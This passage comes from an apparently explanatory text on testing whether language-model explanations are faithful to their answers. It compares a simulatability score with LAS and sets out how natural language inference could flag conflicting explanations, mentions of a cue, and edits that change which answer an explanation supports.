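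Sia and colleagues checked whether their score was higher when the model's new label matched people's. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their score reached 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 for LAS, the simulatability measure that adjusts for leakage. They excluded cases where people's own labels didn't fit the logic of the explanation, and the score was not reliable without this step. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that recognises woodwind instruments will label the new sentence correctly, whatever led to its first answer.

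### Where NLI fits into these tests

NLI is useful for judging the texts that these experiments produce. The table gives four examples.

| Question | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Do two explanations conflict? | "Snowboarding is done outside." | "Snowboarding is not done outside." |
| Does the explanation mention the cue? | The explanation | "A professor gave an opinion." |
| Does it present the cue as a reason? | The explanation | "The professor's opinion is a reason for the answer." |
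| Did an edit change which answer the explanation supports? | The edited explanation | "A dolphin is a fish." |

For the first question, NLI could replace the exact matching that Camburu and colleagues used, which misses conflicts that are phrased differently. They proposed training a detector for such conflicts but left it to future work. Both explanations must be about the same situation, since "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" don't conflict if the images differ.

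Separating the second question from the third would help explain gaps like the one between Young's two methods. The hypothesis has to make clear which question it tests, because an explanation that mentions the professor only to disagree should pass on the second question and fail on the third.

The last check guards against wrongly concluding that the model ignored the explanation. Suppose someone edits explanation (a) to say that dolphins feed their young *rich* milk, and the model still answers "mammal". The edited explanation still entails that answer, so even a model that relied on it completely would answer "mammal". If the edit instead says that animals that feed their young milk are fish, the explanation entails "fish", and an answer of "mammal" shows that the model did not follow the explanation.
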